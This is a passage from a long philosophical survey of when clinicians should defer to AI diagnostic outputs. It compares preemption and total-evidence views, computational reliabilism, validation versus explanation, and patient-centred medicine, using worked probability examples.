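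By this test, the clinician may defer to the system before she looks at the earlier scans and stop deferring once she has seen them. Suppose an operation is worthwhile only if the probability of cancer is above 50%. Once she knows the nodule has not grown, she will no longer want to decide whether to operate based on the system's estimate of 80%.

She may also be unsure whether the system is superior to her at all. Lange cites a formal model by Bokros in support of total evidence views, and on this model she should defer in proportion to her confidence that it is. Suppose the system reports 80%, her own estimate is 20%, and she is 90% confident of the system's superiority. She then takes a weighted average:

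0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 20% = 74%.

At 99% confidence the result is 79.4%. Her own opinion gets no weight only if she is certain that the system is superior, and nobody should be certain of that. So under this model a sensible person never strictly preempts, but the difference hardly matters for a system with a long and excellent record. The average also assumes that she has no evidence that the system lacks. If she has some, she needs the odds calculation as well.

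### Is this preemption with exceptions?

Lange turns his view into a rule with four conditions for withholding or reconsidering deference:

- The question lies outside the domain for which the system has a validated record. The patient might be a child, when the developers tested the system only on adults.
- There are signs of bias or recurring errors, such as a series of missed tumours close to the heart.
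- A comparably reliable authority disagrees, whether it is a person or another AI system.
- The user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider, such as the earlier scans.

If none of these conditions holds, the user defers. Philosophers call such information a *defeater*, because it removes or weakens the support the output gives. Lange argues that looking out for defeaters helps experts keep their skills and gives a reason for human oversight that doesn't depend on moral or political values. He thinks few current systems will easily meet the requirements for deference, though some narrow medical imaging systems come close.

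But a rule of deferring unless one has a defeater looks a lot like preemption with exceptions, and Grundmann's defence of preemption contains much the same exceptions. He imagines a pupil, Sara, who learns that Einstein rejected the idea that any two events either are or are not simultaneous. Her everyday experience suggests that he was wrong, but Einstein had almost certainly considered that sort of experience and was far better than she is at judging what it supports. If she adds it to his testimony anyway, her confidence will differ at least slightly from his. That difference is very probably a mistake, because his confidence was very probably the rational response to all the evidence, including hers.

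On this account, Einstein's judgement is an "undercutting" defeater for Sara's own reasons, which means it indicates that they don't support what they seem to support. Grundmann restricts the argument to cases where the layperson has no reason to think she has relevant evidence the expert lacks. He also excludes cases where the expert relies on considerations from outside his field, or where the evidence permits several equally rational answers. He allows laypeople to consider disagreement among experts. These restrictions cover most of Lange's conditions. The condition about bias and recurring errors concerns whether the source is an expert at all, which a preemptionist also has to check.

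The two views therefore give almost the same verdicts, and the probability calculation explains why. Grundmann assumes that a layperson who adds her own evidence will move away from the expert's view. An ideal reasoner wouldn't, because she would see that the expert's judgement screens off her evidence and would give it no extra weight. By weighing everything, she would reach the same conclusion as she would through preemption.

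They still disagree about what her belief should rest on, because Lange's rule lets her keep her own reasons when she adopts the authority's view.

His rule is less precise than the general view behind it, because it doesn't specify how far a user should move from the AI's output once a condition holds. Suppose the output is an 80% probability that a nodule is malignant. If the user's new evidence favours "benign" by 6 to 1, she should lower that probability to 40%. If it favours "benign" by only 3 to 2, she should lower it to 73% and still think the nodule is probably malignant. A user who applies the total evidence view consistently has to treat these cases differently, whereas one who only switches deference on or off would not.

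Jan Constantin and Thomas Grundmann handle another kind of exception by narrowing the authority's domain. In their example, which Jäger discusses, an astronomer predicts that a comet will be visible, but a layperson looks at a clear sky and can't see it. They say that the question no longer falls within the astronomer's authority, because the layperson's eyesight is as good a method as any the astronomer has. Jäger objects that the astronomer would also lose her authority if the layperson did see the comet, which would be an odd result of a correct prediction. This seems less odd if a clear look at the sky screens off the prediction, so that the prediction adds almost nothing whether or not it was right. In much the same way, an AI system's reading of a scan adds little once a biopsy has been done.

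*The Weaknesses of Weak Preemptionism* criticises qualified versions of preemption because some of them can't explain how a layperson could rationally persist in disagreeing with an authority. Grundmann's version can explain this when the layperson has evidence that the authority lacks, but it is harder to defend when she has no such evidence and simply finds the verdict absurd.

### Verdicts that seem absurd

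In a much-discussed example, a trusted doctor tells a patient to take 4,000 pills an hour. Lackey objects that a patient who has set aside her own reasons has no way to reject this advice. Zagzebski answers that the patient can withdraw her judgement that the doctor is an authority. Grundmann thinks a preemptionist can't say this, because the patient would be relying on reasons that no longer have any weight. He compares her to a person who sees red-looking widgets and then learns from a trustworthy colleague that a red light is shining on them. However vivid the red looks, it gives the person no reason to doubt the colleague.

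On Grundmann's view, a layperson has to accept an expert's verdict even if it seems absurd, unless she has a reason from outside the expert's field to reject it. Such reasons include a logical mistake or the disagreement of other experts. Grundmann doesn't find this troubling, because truths can seem absurd to people who lack the training to understand them. For example, if someone adds 12 metres to a rope that fits tightly around the equator, the rope will stand about 1.9 metres off the ground all the way round, but most people guess that the gap would be close to zero.

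The comparison with the red light is imperfect. White widgets look red under a red light, so the red impressions are to be expected if the colleague is telling the truth, but an absurd verdict is not to be expected from a system that is working properly. Suppose that one image file in 1,000 reaches the system corrupted and that, for an image that looks as harmless as this one, the system returns "99% malignant" once in 10,000 times if the file is sound and once in 10 if it is corrupted. The output is then 1,000 times more likely with a corrupted file, which raises the probability of corruption from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 2. The clinician's impression of the image, which she is not supposed to use under preemption, therefore gives her an excellent reason to check the file.

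A preemptionist could reply that she has to know how rarely a working system produces such a verdict, and that the rope example shows how unreliable a sense of absurdity can be. An experienced radiologist may have a good idea of how rare such verdicts are, but a patient looking at her own scan almost certainly doesn't.

### Finding out what the system has used

Both sides agree that the clinician should adopt the output if it already reflects everything she knows, and that she may adjust it if it doesn't. In practice, they disagree largely about whether she can tell which is the case. She can't learn this from the system's general record. *Expert Authority and Its Assessment* (2025) argues similarly that a person's authority on a particular question, unlike her expertise, depends on how well founded her belief about that question is.

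Opacity makes it harder to find out whether a system has already used a piece of evidence, but how much harder depends on the evidence. The clinician can usually learn what data a system receives, so she can tell that a system that analyses a single image did not use a blood test. But the irregular edge of a nodule is part of the image, and perhaps nobody can tell her whether the network used it.

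She can allow for this uncertainty. Suppose that, after considering both the output and her own evidence, she thinks there is a 50% chance that the system has already used that evidence fully and a 50% chance that it has not used it at all. Her probability of cancer should then be 60%, halfway between 80% and 40%. She should think that cancer is more likely than not unless she is at least 75% confident that the system missed her evidence.

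A hospital can also test whether an output screens off other evidence without knowing how the model works. It can take past patients who received an output of about 80% and whose diagnosis is now certain, and compare those whose nodules had grown with those whose nodules had not. If cancer was equally common in both groups, the output screens off growth. If cancer was less common in patients without growth, doctors can use the difference to decide how far to adjust the estimate. Opacity is therefore less of an obstacle than Lange suggests for common kinds of evidence, though the test is little use for evidence that hardly any past patients had.

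### People who weigh badly

Preemptionists can also argue that even if an ideal reasoner would weigh all her evidence, real people may do this so badly that they would be better off not trying. Grundmann says that a layperson may count evidence twice, use evidence that the expert would recognise as false or irrelevant, or misjudge how much her evidence is worth.

In the example of the 1,000 patients, the clinician gained 40 correct diagnoses by reversing the verdict for only the 200 patients whose nodules had not grown. Suppose she also reverses it for some of the other 800, for reasons that have no bearing on cancer. Since 90% of those 800 have malignant nodules, each such reversal reduces her correct diagnoses by 0.8 on average, and 50 reversals would erase her gain. The clinicians in Leli and Filskov's study, who could see the formula's output and still did worse than the formula, may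 have had good reasons for some of their overrides and lost more correct diagnoses through the rest than they gained.

This reply concerns the method that a fallible person should use to form her beliefs, so it doesn't refute the total evidence view as an account of what the evidence supports. The best method may also depend on the person and the kind of evidence. A clinician might do best to defer by default and adjust the output only for a short list of facts, such as lack of growth, using fixed amounts worked out from past cases. She would then take account of evidence that the system lacks, as Lange wants, but would rarely have to decide for herself how much weight to give it.

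Jarczewski asks what positive duties people might have towards their epistemic superiors if preemption is wrong. For AI, a plausible answer is that a user should give the output as much weight as the system's record supports, and depart from it only when she has evidence that she has good reason to think the output doesn't already reflect.

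## The case for relying on a tested system without an explanation

A hospital can test whether a system's output already accounts for a nodule's growth without knowing how the system works. Similarly, several philosophers and ethicists think a clinician may rely on a properly tested system's output even if nobody can say why it returned "malignant" for a particular patient.

### Computational reliabilism

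The most developed version of this view is *computational reliabilism*, which Durán and Formanek (2018) worked out for computer simulations in *Grounds for trust*. It adapts process reliabilism, Alvin Goldman's theory from the 1970s that a belief is justified if it results from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. When a child sees a dog across the street, her good eyesight justifies her belief that a dog is there, even if she knows nothing about optics.

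To answer a sceptical worry about opacity, Durán and Formanek treat a computation as a kind of argument whose steps lead from the data to the result. They call it opaque to a person who can't access and check every step. If checking the steps were the only way to justify a result, nobody would be justified in believing the results of most scientific computing. They conclude that the justification has to come from outside the computation, from evidence that the process is reliable.

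Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, apply this to medicine. They imagine "dose-AI", an opaque system that calculates chemotherapy doses, and say that medical staff can justifiably trust its results if it is reliable. To judge that, people can look at four indicators:

- Verification and validation. Developers compare the system's calculations with known solutions and its outputs with real data.
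- Robustness analysis. Researchers find out whether a result reflects a real feature of the disease or only a simplification in the model.
- A history of successful and unsuccessful implementations. Methods that worked in earlier systems count in a new system's favour, and methods that failed count against it.
- Expert knowledge. Specialists contribute to the system and judge whether it is suitable.

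No single indicator guarantees reliability. In *Response to our reviewers*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) add that the list of indicators can be extended, and they accept a suggestion to include measures of a system's uncertainty.

They also argue that an explanation wouldn't remove the need for such evidence. Many explanations of AI outputs come from a second program, which might produce a map of the image regions that most affected the AI's output. A clinician who sees the nodule's edge highlighted on this map still has to ask whether the map correctly represents what the AI did, and the second program may be just as opaque. This is a good objection to post hoc explanations, but it doesn't apply to a model simple enough to follow directly, such as a short sum of weighted facts.

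Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) point out in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms* that Durán and Jongsma elsewhere call transparency necessary for establishing reliability, which seems to contradict their main claim. Durán and Jongsma's view is more consistent if transparency is one useful indicator of reliability among others.

### Why a good test result is not enough

Computational reliabilism requires more than accuracy on a test. In *Beyond transparency*, Durán (2025) illustrates this with a neural network that the computer scientists Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang developed in 2016 to identify criminals from their faces. They used more than 1,850 identity photographs, about 1,120 of people without criminal convictions and the rest of people who had convictions or were wanted for crimes. The network scored 0.954 on a standard measure of how well a classifier separates two groups.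 Given one photograph from each group, it would rate the convicted or wanted person's face as more criminal about 95% of the time.

Wu and Zhang also retrained the network with the labels "criminal" and "non-criminal" assigned at random. Its accuracy fell to 48%, about the same as guessing, which suggested that the original result didn't come from overfitting to the photographs. They announced a "law of normality for faces of non-criminals".

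Durán now sorts reliability indicators into three types. The first concerns technical performance, such as error rates and the handling of data. The second concerns scientific practice, including whether the system uses established concepts and theories. The third is social, and covers debate, replication and whether the relevant communities eventually accept or reject the system. The face classifier does well on technical performance but has almost no connection with what people know about crime. Who counts as a criminal depends on laws, and research on criminality draws on psychology and social conditions, whereas the network used only features such as the curve of a mouth. Learning that it returned "criminal" because of someone's mouth would explain the output but give us no better reason to think that the person is a criminal.

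A strict reliabilist might ask why theory should matter here, since most beliefs based on the classifier would be true if it were right about the great majority of faces. One answer is that background knowledge is evidence about reliability. Because we know of no link between mouths and crime, an accidental difference between the two sets of photographs may be a more likely explanation of the high score. Wu and Zhang tried to rule out differences in lighting, angle and clothing, but Durán still doubts that the accuracy would hold for a larger and more varied collection.

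Sometimes Durán seems to go further by making a connection with established science part of what justification requires, however accurate the system is. That would no longer be simple reliabilism, and it could exclude systems that find real patterns no theory predicts. But his discussion of BenevolentAI, a system that searches for drugs, allows for such systems. BenevolentAI used known relationships between genes, diseases and drugs to suggest the arthritis drug baricitinib as a treatment for COVID-19. Durán imagines a version that reaches the same suggestion through data analysis alone. He says researchers shouldn't take that suggestion at face value, but could believe it once they had compared it with what they knew about the disease and clinical trials had shown that the drug was useful.

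### Medicines that nobody could explain

The ethicist Alex John London argues that medicine has long relied on trials to support treatments that doctors can't explain. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without understanding its mechanism, and they have used lithium to stabilise mood for decades although why it works remains uncertain. Clinicians also often can't explain how they judge that a treatment will suit a patient with several other illnesses.

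Plausible explanations can do harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they thought removing as much tissue as possible would make breast cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed this theory was false. *Putting explainable AI in context* (Theunissen and Browning, 2022) quotes London as saying that when the demand for explanations takes priority over careful testing, "patients suffer, resources are wasted, and progress is delayed".

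Suppose a hospital can buy an opaque system that detects 95 of every 100 cancers or an interpretable one that detects 90, with the same number of false alarms. The interpretable system would miss five more cancers in every hundred, so its explanations would have to prevent at least as much harm in some other way to make up for this. London restricts the argument to fields where people know little about the underlying causes. Engineers can explain why a bridge will stand, so it is reasonable to expect them to. He also wants regulators to limit each system to the tasks on which it has passed suitable tests.

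Some clinicians think about AI in much the same way. One clinician interviewed for *I don't think people are ready to trust these algorithms* would trust an AI system after a good randomised trial, as they would a new heart drug. Others in the study wanted to know how the algorithms worked and disliked the idea of "blind faith" in them.

London and critics of opaque systems draw different lessons from a much-discussed neural network for pneumonia patients. It predicted that patients with asthma were less likely to die than other patients, though doctors know that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. Asthmatic patients had a lower death rate because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care. The critics conclude that people need to see what a model has learned, because a hospital that used these predictions to decide whom to send home might send home patients in great danger.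 London replies that the network was right about how patients fare with the usual care, and that the mistake would be to use it to predict how they would fare without that care, which nobody had tested it on. He is right about what the network predicted, but a readable model can help people notice that they are using it to answer the wrong question.

London's argument also depends on a conflict between accuracy and explainability. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need!*, cites several studies that found no clear trade-off between them. If an interpretable model detects as many cancers as an opaque one, London's argument gives no reason to prefer the opaque one. In the thesis *Black-box AI in Medicine*, Mishra expects opaque models to keep an advantage, because interpretable ones depend on human understanding of the subject, which is unlikely to grow as fast as data and computing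 power. A hospital can test both kinds of model on a particular task to see whether the opaque one is more accurate.

The comparison with medicines also has limits. Véliz and colleagues note that aspirin always works in the same way, whereas many algorithms change as they receive new data. The world can also change around an algorithm. A system might correctly learn to associate living near a toxic factory with severe cancer, and then diagnose it too often after the factory closes. But they recommend randomised trials as the remedy, so their objection supports London's demand for testing and mainly shows that one round may not be enough.

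Explanations can also mislead. *In humble defence of unexplainable black box prediction models in healthcare* (2025) warns that clinicians tend to read them as accounts of what causes a disease. They may then trust a model too much because its explanation fits what they already believe, or wrongly dismiss it because the explanation doesn't. The paper recommends basing trust on validation and on studies of whether a model improves decisions.

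### What people want from an interpretation

Krishnan (2020) argues in *Against Interpretability* that "interpretability" has no precise meaning for algorithms and that people usually want it as a means to something else, such as a justification for believing an output or an assurance that the system doesn't discriminate. She thinks they can have both without interpreting the system.

A complete account of how a neural network produced the output "malignant" would describe how the image activated certain units, which activated others. Pedeferri (2021), in a summary also titled *Against Interpretability*, repeats Krishnan's comparison with someone who is asked for the reasons behind an answer and describes how their neurons are firing. The description might be entirely true, but it wouldn't justify the answer. According to Buijsman, Krishnan thinks the justification comes from the reliability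 of the process instead.

The comparison is convincing against a bare list of causes, but less so against an explanation in medical terms, such as "the nodule has an irregular edge", because a clinician could check whether the edge is irregular and judge whether that supports the diagnosis. Krishnan can accept that such an explanation would be useful, since she claims only that people can justify relying on a system without one.

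A hospital can check a system for bias by comparing its results for different groups of patients, even if nobody knows what happens inside the network. Suppose the system misses 5 of every 100 cancers in men and 15 of every 100 in women. Developers can try to correct this, for instance by retraining the system on more scans of women. However, such checks reveal only differences between groups that someone has thought to compare, and each group must contain enough cases. Knowing which features the network responds to might suggest a comparison that nobody had considered.

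### The person who reads the result

Durán and Formanek focus on whether a computation is reliable, but a clinician's belief also depends on how she reads the result. Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, therefore want to extend computational reliabilism to the user. They describe a rescue robot whose screen might label an object "door, 100%". An inexperienced operator may take this as beyond doubt, while someone who knows the system's limits will be more careful. Because the same output can lead to reliable beliefs in one user and unreliable ones in another, testing the software alone doesn't show whether a particular user's beliefs will be reliable.

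Schmidt and Blatt also think that a process must be right more often to count as reliable when more is at stake. They use a well-known example in which someone remembers that the bank is open on Saturdays. We may say that she knows this if being wrong would cost her a small fine, but deny it if being wrong would be disastrous. Philosophers disagree about such cases. On one alternative view, her evidence supports the same confidence in both, and the stakes affect only how confident she needs to be before she acts. A 93% probability of cancer would then be equally justified whether the next step was a biopsy or major surgery, though it might be high enough only for the biopsy. This alternative fits better with a purely epistemic obligation, because on Schmidt and Blatt's view moral considerations help determine whether a belief is justified.

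Another difficulty is whether the user needs her own reasons to think the system is reliable. Imagine two clinicians who use the same reliable system equally well. One has read the validation studies, while the other trusts the system because she liked the salesman. A simple reliabilist must say that both clinicians' beliefs are justified, even though the second would have trusted a bad system just as readily. Schmidt and Blatt say that a responsible user must also have reasons to think the process is reliable. They point out that Durán and Formanek ask for such reasons too, so computational reliabilism never depended only on the process's actual reliability.

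Schmidt and Blatt would have the clinician rely on independent certifiers rather than carry out the studies herself. The certifiers would test how people and systems work together, and the developers would give them a list of the main design choices and expected problems. Theunissen and Browning want clinicians to have an "institutional explanation" of how a system's makers designed and tested it, what it is for, and how they will keep it accurate. They mention a Google system for detecting diabetic eye disease that was about 90% accurate on good images but struggled with the blurred and badly lit images it was given in practice. The nurses who had to use it could not have predicted this problem from the accuracy figure alone.

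A user can have all these grounds without knowing why the system gave a particular output. The objection therefore counts against relying on a system blindly, but not against relying on an opaque one.

### From permission to duty

Durán, Krishnan and their allies argue that a clinician *may* rely on an opaque system, but it doesn't follow that she *must*. A system might be reliable enough to justify the belief of someone with no better source, but a radiologist who is more accurate than the system has no duty to adopt its verdict. Suppose two equally accurate systems disagree about a scan. The clinician would have been justified in believing either one if it had been the only one available, but she can't have a duty to believe both.

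A duty to defer requires further conditions. The system must be more accurate than the clinician's other options, including her own judgement after she has seen its output. She must know this or be able to find it out, and she must have no good reason to doubt the output in this case. The duty also depends on the principle that people who want the right answer ought to use the most accurate source they know of. The track-record argument supports this principle, though less strongly when the clinician can suspend judgement.

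London comes closer to supporting a duty to defer because he compares systems and asks what happens to patients if a hospital chooses the less accurate one. But the duty he supports is a moral one, based on harm to patients, and it applies mainly to the people who select and regulate systems. A hospital could have a duty to buy the best system without its clinicians having a duty to believe every output. Durán and Jongsma are even more cautious. They say that justified belief in a result is necessary but not sufficient for acting on it.

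### A proof that people can believe before they understand it

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with the company's AI, Claude, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, 2026). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Reading it at one line every ten seconds, eight hours a day and 250 days a year, would take almost 24 years. The day after its release, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct after several independent checks (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). People therefore had excellent grounds for believing the theorem long before anyone could have understood the whole proof.

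Those grounds come from the program that checks the proof, not from Claude's record in mathematics. Every step of a Lean proof has to follow from axioms, definitions or earlier results by fixed rules, and this comparatively small program checks that it does. Experts can examine the program and write others to repeat the check. They also have to make sure that the formal statement expresses the Riemann hypothesis, but they can do that without reading the proof. The check has far too many steps for a person to follow, so people still rely on a computation they can't survey, as Durán and Formanek describe.

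Once a reliable checker has accepted a proof, the record of the model that wrote it matters little, as a calculation with invented figures shows. Suppose that only 1 in 100 of a model's long proofs is correct, and that the checker accepts all correct proofs and one in a million faulty ones. The odds that a given proof is correct are 1 to 99 before the check and about 10,000 to 1 after the checker accepts it. If nine in ten of the model's proofs were correct, the odds after acceptance would be 9 million to 1, but either figure is enough for belief. Permission to believe the theorem then comes very close to a duty to believe it, because someone who knows all this would need a specific reason to doubt it, such as a fault in the checker.

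A proof can be checked using only the proof and the rules, but a diagnosis can't, because whether a nodule is malignant depends on the cells in the patient's lung. A computer might prove that the diagnostic software never crashes, but it can't prove from axioms that a patient has cancer. The closest equivalent to a proof checker is a biopsy, which carries its own risks, and a clinician who has the biopsy result hardly needs the system's diagnosis.

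People often have to decide whether to act on a prediction about the future before they can check it, and acting on it can make checking impossible. If doctors give a baby antibiotics because a system predicts a dangerous infection, and the baby stays well, they may never learn whether the prediction was wrong or the drugs worked. People deciding whether to believe such a prediction usually have to go by how the system did in other cases.

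## The case that decision-makers need to understand

Suppose the clinician adopts the verdict "malignant" because of the system's record, and the nodule is malignant. Critics of opaque systems think she may still be worse off for not knowing why the system returned that verdict, because she can't tell whether this output is one of the system's mistakes, can't give the patient reasons for the diagnosis, and doesn't learn why the nodule is cancerous.

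A doctor who can't spot an AI's mistakes suffers an epistemic loss, because she can be left with a false belief she might have avoided. Not learning the reasons for a diagnosis is also an epistemic loss, but of understanding, and her diagnosis may still be correct. Being unable to justify a decision to her patient is mainly a moral loss, since she may owe the patient reasons even when she has excellent grounds for the diagnosis. A moral consideration can override a duty to defer or limit how she acts on the AI's verdict, but only an epistemic one can show that she shouldn't believe it.

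### Spotting the system's mistakes

Lim, Schaefer and Savulescu (2025), in *Critical Engagement*, describe a doctor who favours one treatment until a transparent AI model recommends another. She sees that the model gave weight to the patient's ethnicity, investigates, and changes her mind when she learns of a link between that ethnicity and certain genetic dispositions to a disease. In a variant of the case, the model makes a rare mistake about ethnicity, and the doctor notices it and keeps to her own plan. If the model had been opaque, she would have seen only that it disagreed with her.

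Lim and colleagues admit that the doctor in the original case would also have chosen the right treatment if she had deferred. Knowing the model's reasons makes her more accurate only when the model is wrong and she can tell. The condition on overrides still applies, so the reasons have to help her pick out disagreements in which the model is more likely to be wrong than right. A doctor who dismissed every recommendation that mentioned ethnicity could do worse than one who never saw the reasons.

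Explanations might also help people anticipate a system's mistakes. Buijsman gives the example of Tesla's self-driving software, which mistook the full moon for an orange traffic light and slowed cars down on the highway. People generally discover such faults in opaque systems only through extensive testing. The moon's colour and shape made this fault easy to diagnose afterwards, but he expects many other faults to be subtler.

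A user who can't tell good outputs from bad ones may also ignore the good ones. Hildt (2025), in *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?*, discusses a randomised trial in which software analysed emergency calls in Copenhagen and alerted the dispatchers to likely cardiac arrests. The software missed fewer cardiac arrests than the dispatchers did and recognised them faster, but its alerts did not significantly increase the number that the dispatchers identified. Hildt thinks the lack of explanations could be part of the reason. But nobody has studied why the dispatchers acted as they did, and the large number of false alerts might explain their behaviour just as well.

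Lim and colleagues also see a threat to the doctor's integrity, meaning loyalty to her own convictions. If she defers to an opaque model, she sets aside her judgement without knowing what was wrong with it. If she refuses, she knowingly chooses what is probably the worse treatment. But a doctor who has studied the model's record may be convinced that its recommendations are better than hers. When she follows them, she acts on that conviction, much as a general practitioner does when he accepts a specialist's opinion.

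### What the doctor can tell the patient

Bjerring and Busch are more concerned with the patient. They argue that doctors have an obligation to defer to superior systems, but that doctors who honour it will violate the ideals of patient-centred medicine. Those ideals require doctors to respect patients as people with their own values and circumstances, and to treat them as equal partners in decisions. A doctor who relies on an opaque system can still ask about a patient's values. Equal partnership is harder, because it requires what Bjerring and Busch, quoting an article on health policy, describe as "shared information, shared deliberation, and shared mind".

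Their argument runs as follows:

1. Patients can make rational and autonomous decisions only if they can make sense of the relevant medical information.
2. Doctors who follow a black box can't explain how or why it reached its recommendation.
3. So they can't give patients information that patients need in order to decide rationally.

In Bjerring and Busch's main example, a network trained on the records of millions of patients predicts a highly aggressive type of breast cancer. It uses hundreds of variables and is much more accurate than any human expert, but nobody can explain the correlations it has found. A doctor examines a patient, Mary, enters the results, and receives an estimate that she is 92% likely to develop the disease. He adopts this estimate and tells her. When Mary asks why her risk is so high, he can only say that the system has analysed a vast amount of data about people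 like her and is very reliable. Bjerring and Busch doubt that most people would find this even minimally informative.

They then suppose that the network also ranks treatments. It gives a high probability of success to removing both breasts, and low probabilities to chemotherapy and hormonal treatment. Mary would much prefer hormonal treatment. Her doctor can discuss the side effects of each option with her, but he can't tell her why the one she wants scored so badly.

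The argument is weaker for the diagnosis than for the treatment. Suppose the doctor ignored the network and instead used familiar risk factors to estimate a risk of 20%, which he could explain step by step. Mary would understand this estimate, but she would be basing a serious decision on a number that was probably wrong. Sharing information with her surely includes telling her the network's figure of 92%.

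An explanation of the treatment scores could change what Mary ought to choose. Hormonal treatment may have scored badly mainly because many earlier patients found the side effects unbearable and stopped taking the tablets. If Mary is determined to keep taking them, her chances may be better than the score indicates. Neither she nor her doctor can find this out from the network, so they lack evidence about her case as well as an explanation to discuss.

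Bjerring and Busch also describe a doctor who expects a patient to distrust a black box. She may feel compelled to recommend a treatment she knows is less promising, because she can explain it and the patient is more likely to accept it.

### Are human experts any less opaque?

London's comparison with medicines suggests an objection. If doctors can practise patient-centred medicine while using drugs and making medical judgements they can't explain, it isn't clear why they couldn't do so while using an opaque network.

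Bjerring and Busch reply that somebody can usually explain what an individual doctor can't. A general practitioner may not know how a blood test works, but a specialist or researcher does. With a black-box system, no expert can explain why it connects a particular input with a particular output.

Nobody knows why some drugs work. Bjerring and Busch say a doctor can still tell the patient about the age, sex and ethnicity of the people in the trials, how researchers tested the drug, and how large the effect was. These facts may answer some of the patient's questions. A network's estimate, by contrast, might depend on a mixture of education, distance to work, coffee consumption, hair colour and holidays in Italy, which would make no sense to anyone even if researchers managed to extract it.

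This reply compares a drug's performance in trials with a network's inner workings. If a hospital has validated Mary's network, her doctor can tell her who took part in the study and how many of the women with scores of about 92% later developed cancer. He would have the same kind of information about the drug. He also can't learn from the drug's trial results why it should work for Mary in particular.

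Bjerring and Busch also argue that black-box systems change whom the patient has to trust. A doctor who can't explain a treatment can still ask the patient to trust her as a medical expert. With a black box, doctor and patient both have good reason to rely on the system, but neither can explain its results, so the patient may come to see the system as the real expert. This seems right, but it doesn't give the patient a reason to doubt the system's output.

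They acknowledge that they chose extreme cases and that many medical systems will be less opaque. They also cite evidence that patients differ in how involved they want to be in decisions about cancer. A doctor could therefore ask Mary how much explanation she wants before assuming that she can't decide without it.

### Explanation or validation

*On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine* (Holm, 2023) contrasts two views about when a clinician is justified in using an opaque AI output to make a medical decision. On the *Explanation View*, she is justified only if she receives a post hoc explanation, generated after the output, that enables her to understand why the system produced it. On the *Validation View*, she is justified if the system has passed the safety and reliability tests that apply to drugs and medical devices. London and the computational reliabilists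 are close to the Validation View.

Holm defends the demand for explanations by appealing to evidence-based medicine. This approach requires clinicians to combine the best research with their own expertise and the patient's values, and many of its supporters want doctor and patient to make decisions together. Holm thinks a doctor discussing the removal of both breasts with someone like Mary needs to be able to say why the system recommends it. Telling her that the system has a good record doesn't seem to be enough.

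His conclusion is narrower than the Explanation View as he defines it. He allows that validation can give a clinician good reason to think the system is right, and that this reason alone may sometimes justify deferring to it. He requires an explanation only for decisions governed by the ideal of shared decision-making. A radiologist who uses a system overnight to sort scans by urgency might not need one, but a surgeon planning an operation with a patient would. On this account, the requirement to explain comes from what doctors owe to patients, and it does not rule out a duty to believe the output.

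Holm adds that no output can by itself settle what to do for a particular patient. His imagined patient, Hannah, might reject a treatment because it would end an activity she loves or conflict with her religion. This is true, but an account of how the system works won't tell the doctor what Hannah values. Lim and colleagues discuss a patient named Hal, whose AI recommends palliative care over chemotherapy. The explanation shows that the system gave a lot of weight to his liking for badminton. That explanation may be accurate, but it still wouldn't help Hal decide. He would learn more from a description of life with each treatment.

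### Explaining the decision and not the system

In *Accuracy is not all you need!*, Buijsman asks whether people may use opaque systems for high-stakes decisions. He does not claim that *believing* their outputs requires explanations. He argues partly from evidence that accurate systems often fail to improve their users' decisions, and partly from ideas about fair procedure, on which people can have a legitimate complaint about how an institution reached a decision, even a correct one.

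He surveys several arguments of this kind. Kate Vredenburgh bases a right to explanations on self-advocacy. People need to know how a system of rules works so that they can present their case, plan ahead, and object to mistakes. Someone whose insurer has rejected her claim, for example, can't challenge the insurer's reasoning without knowing it. Vaassen argues that people need explanations to shape their lives according to their own goals, and Chan argues that doctors must be able to explain a diagnosis or treatment to respect a patient's autonomy and dignity. Seth Lazar appeals to democratic legitimacy. AI systems create and intensify relations of power, and he thinks those who exercise that power owe explanations even if they use it for the common good.

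These arguments apply most clearly to decisions by institutions. A claimant may be able to change an insurer's decision by correcting its records or challenging its rules. A patient can point out that the doctor has the wrong scan, but her arguments can't change whether a tumour is malignant. She has more room for self-advocacy in the choice of treatment.

Buijsman accepts that institutions can meet some of these demands without explaining individual outputs, by publishing what a system is for, how well it performs and what biases it has. People can use this information to object to the system's use in general, but not to challenge the reasoning in their own case. Since current methods can't properly explain the outputs of opaque systems, strictly requiring such explanations would rule these systems out for high-stakes decisions.

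He proposes instead that people should be able to explain the final *decision*, which they can do if the system contributes at an earlier stage. He gives three examples:

- A system for patients who may have sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, suggests possible diagnoses and further tests. Doctors make the diagnosis from the test results, which they know how to interpret.
- In a Swedish breast cancer screening study, one radiologist and an AI system examined each mammogram independently, where normally two radiologists would do so. If either suspected cancer, the woman went for further tests.
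- A health insurer's system automatically pays claims with high scores. An employee examines all the others without AI assistance, so a person can explain every rejection.

The lung scan suits this arrangement well. If the output "malignant" leads the clinician to order a biopsy, the pathologist can explain the diagnosis by describing the cells, and nobody needs to explain the network. The arrangement works less well for the screening programme. If a woman is recalled only because the system flagged her, follow-up tests can explain her eventual diagnosis, but she can't learn why she was flagged and had to spend anxious weeks waiting for it.

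Buijsman largely avoids the question of deference by giving the system tasks in which its output isn't the decision. This isn't always possible. No test can show today whether Mary will develop cancer in ten years, so her doctor has to use the network's estimate or a less accurate one. A doctor who reads all the test results may also sometimes be less accurate than the system. Buijsman concedes that if an opaque system leads to better results despite the problems he describes, we can't object to it on the basis of outcomes. The procedural arguments would then have to justify accepting some extra mistakes.

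### Explanations that don't match the system

One objection to asking for explanations is that the available ones may be misleading. Holm discusses two versions of this objection, and both apply to heat maps, which use colour to show the parts of an image that most affected an output. If the edge of a nodule is red, the clinician knows that the edge affected the output, but not whether the network responded to its shape, its brightness or a flaw in the image. She will probably assume that it responded to whatever she considers important there. Holm calls this the *interpretability gap*.

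Post hoc explanations may also be unfaithful, meaning that they don't represent how the system reached its output. Many come from a second program, which builds a simpler model that roughly imitates the system. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin says that such explanations "must be wrong", because they misrepresent the original system.

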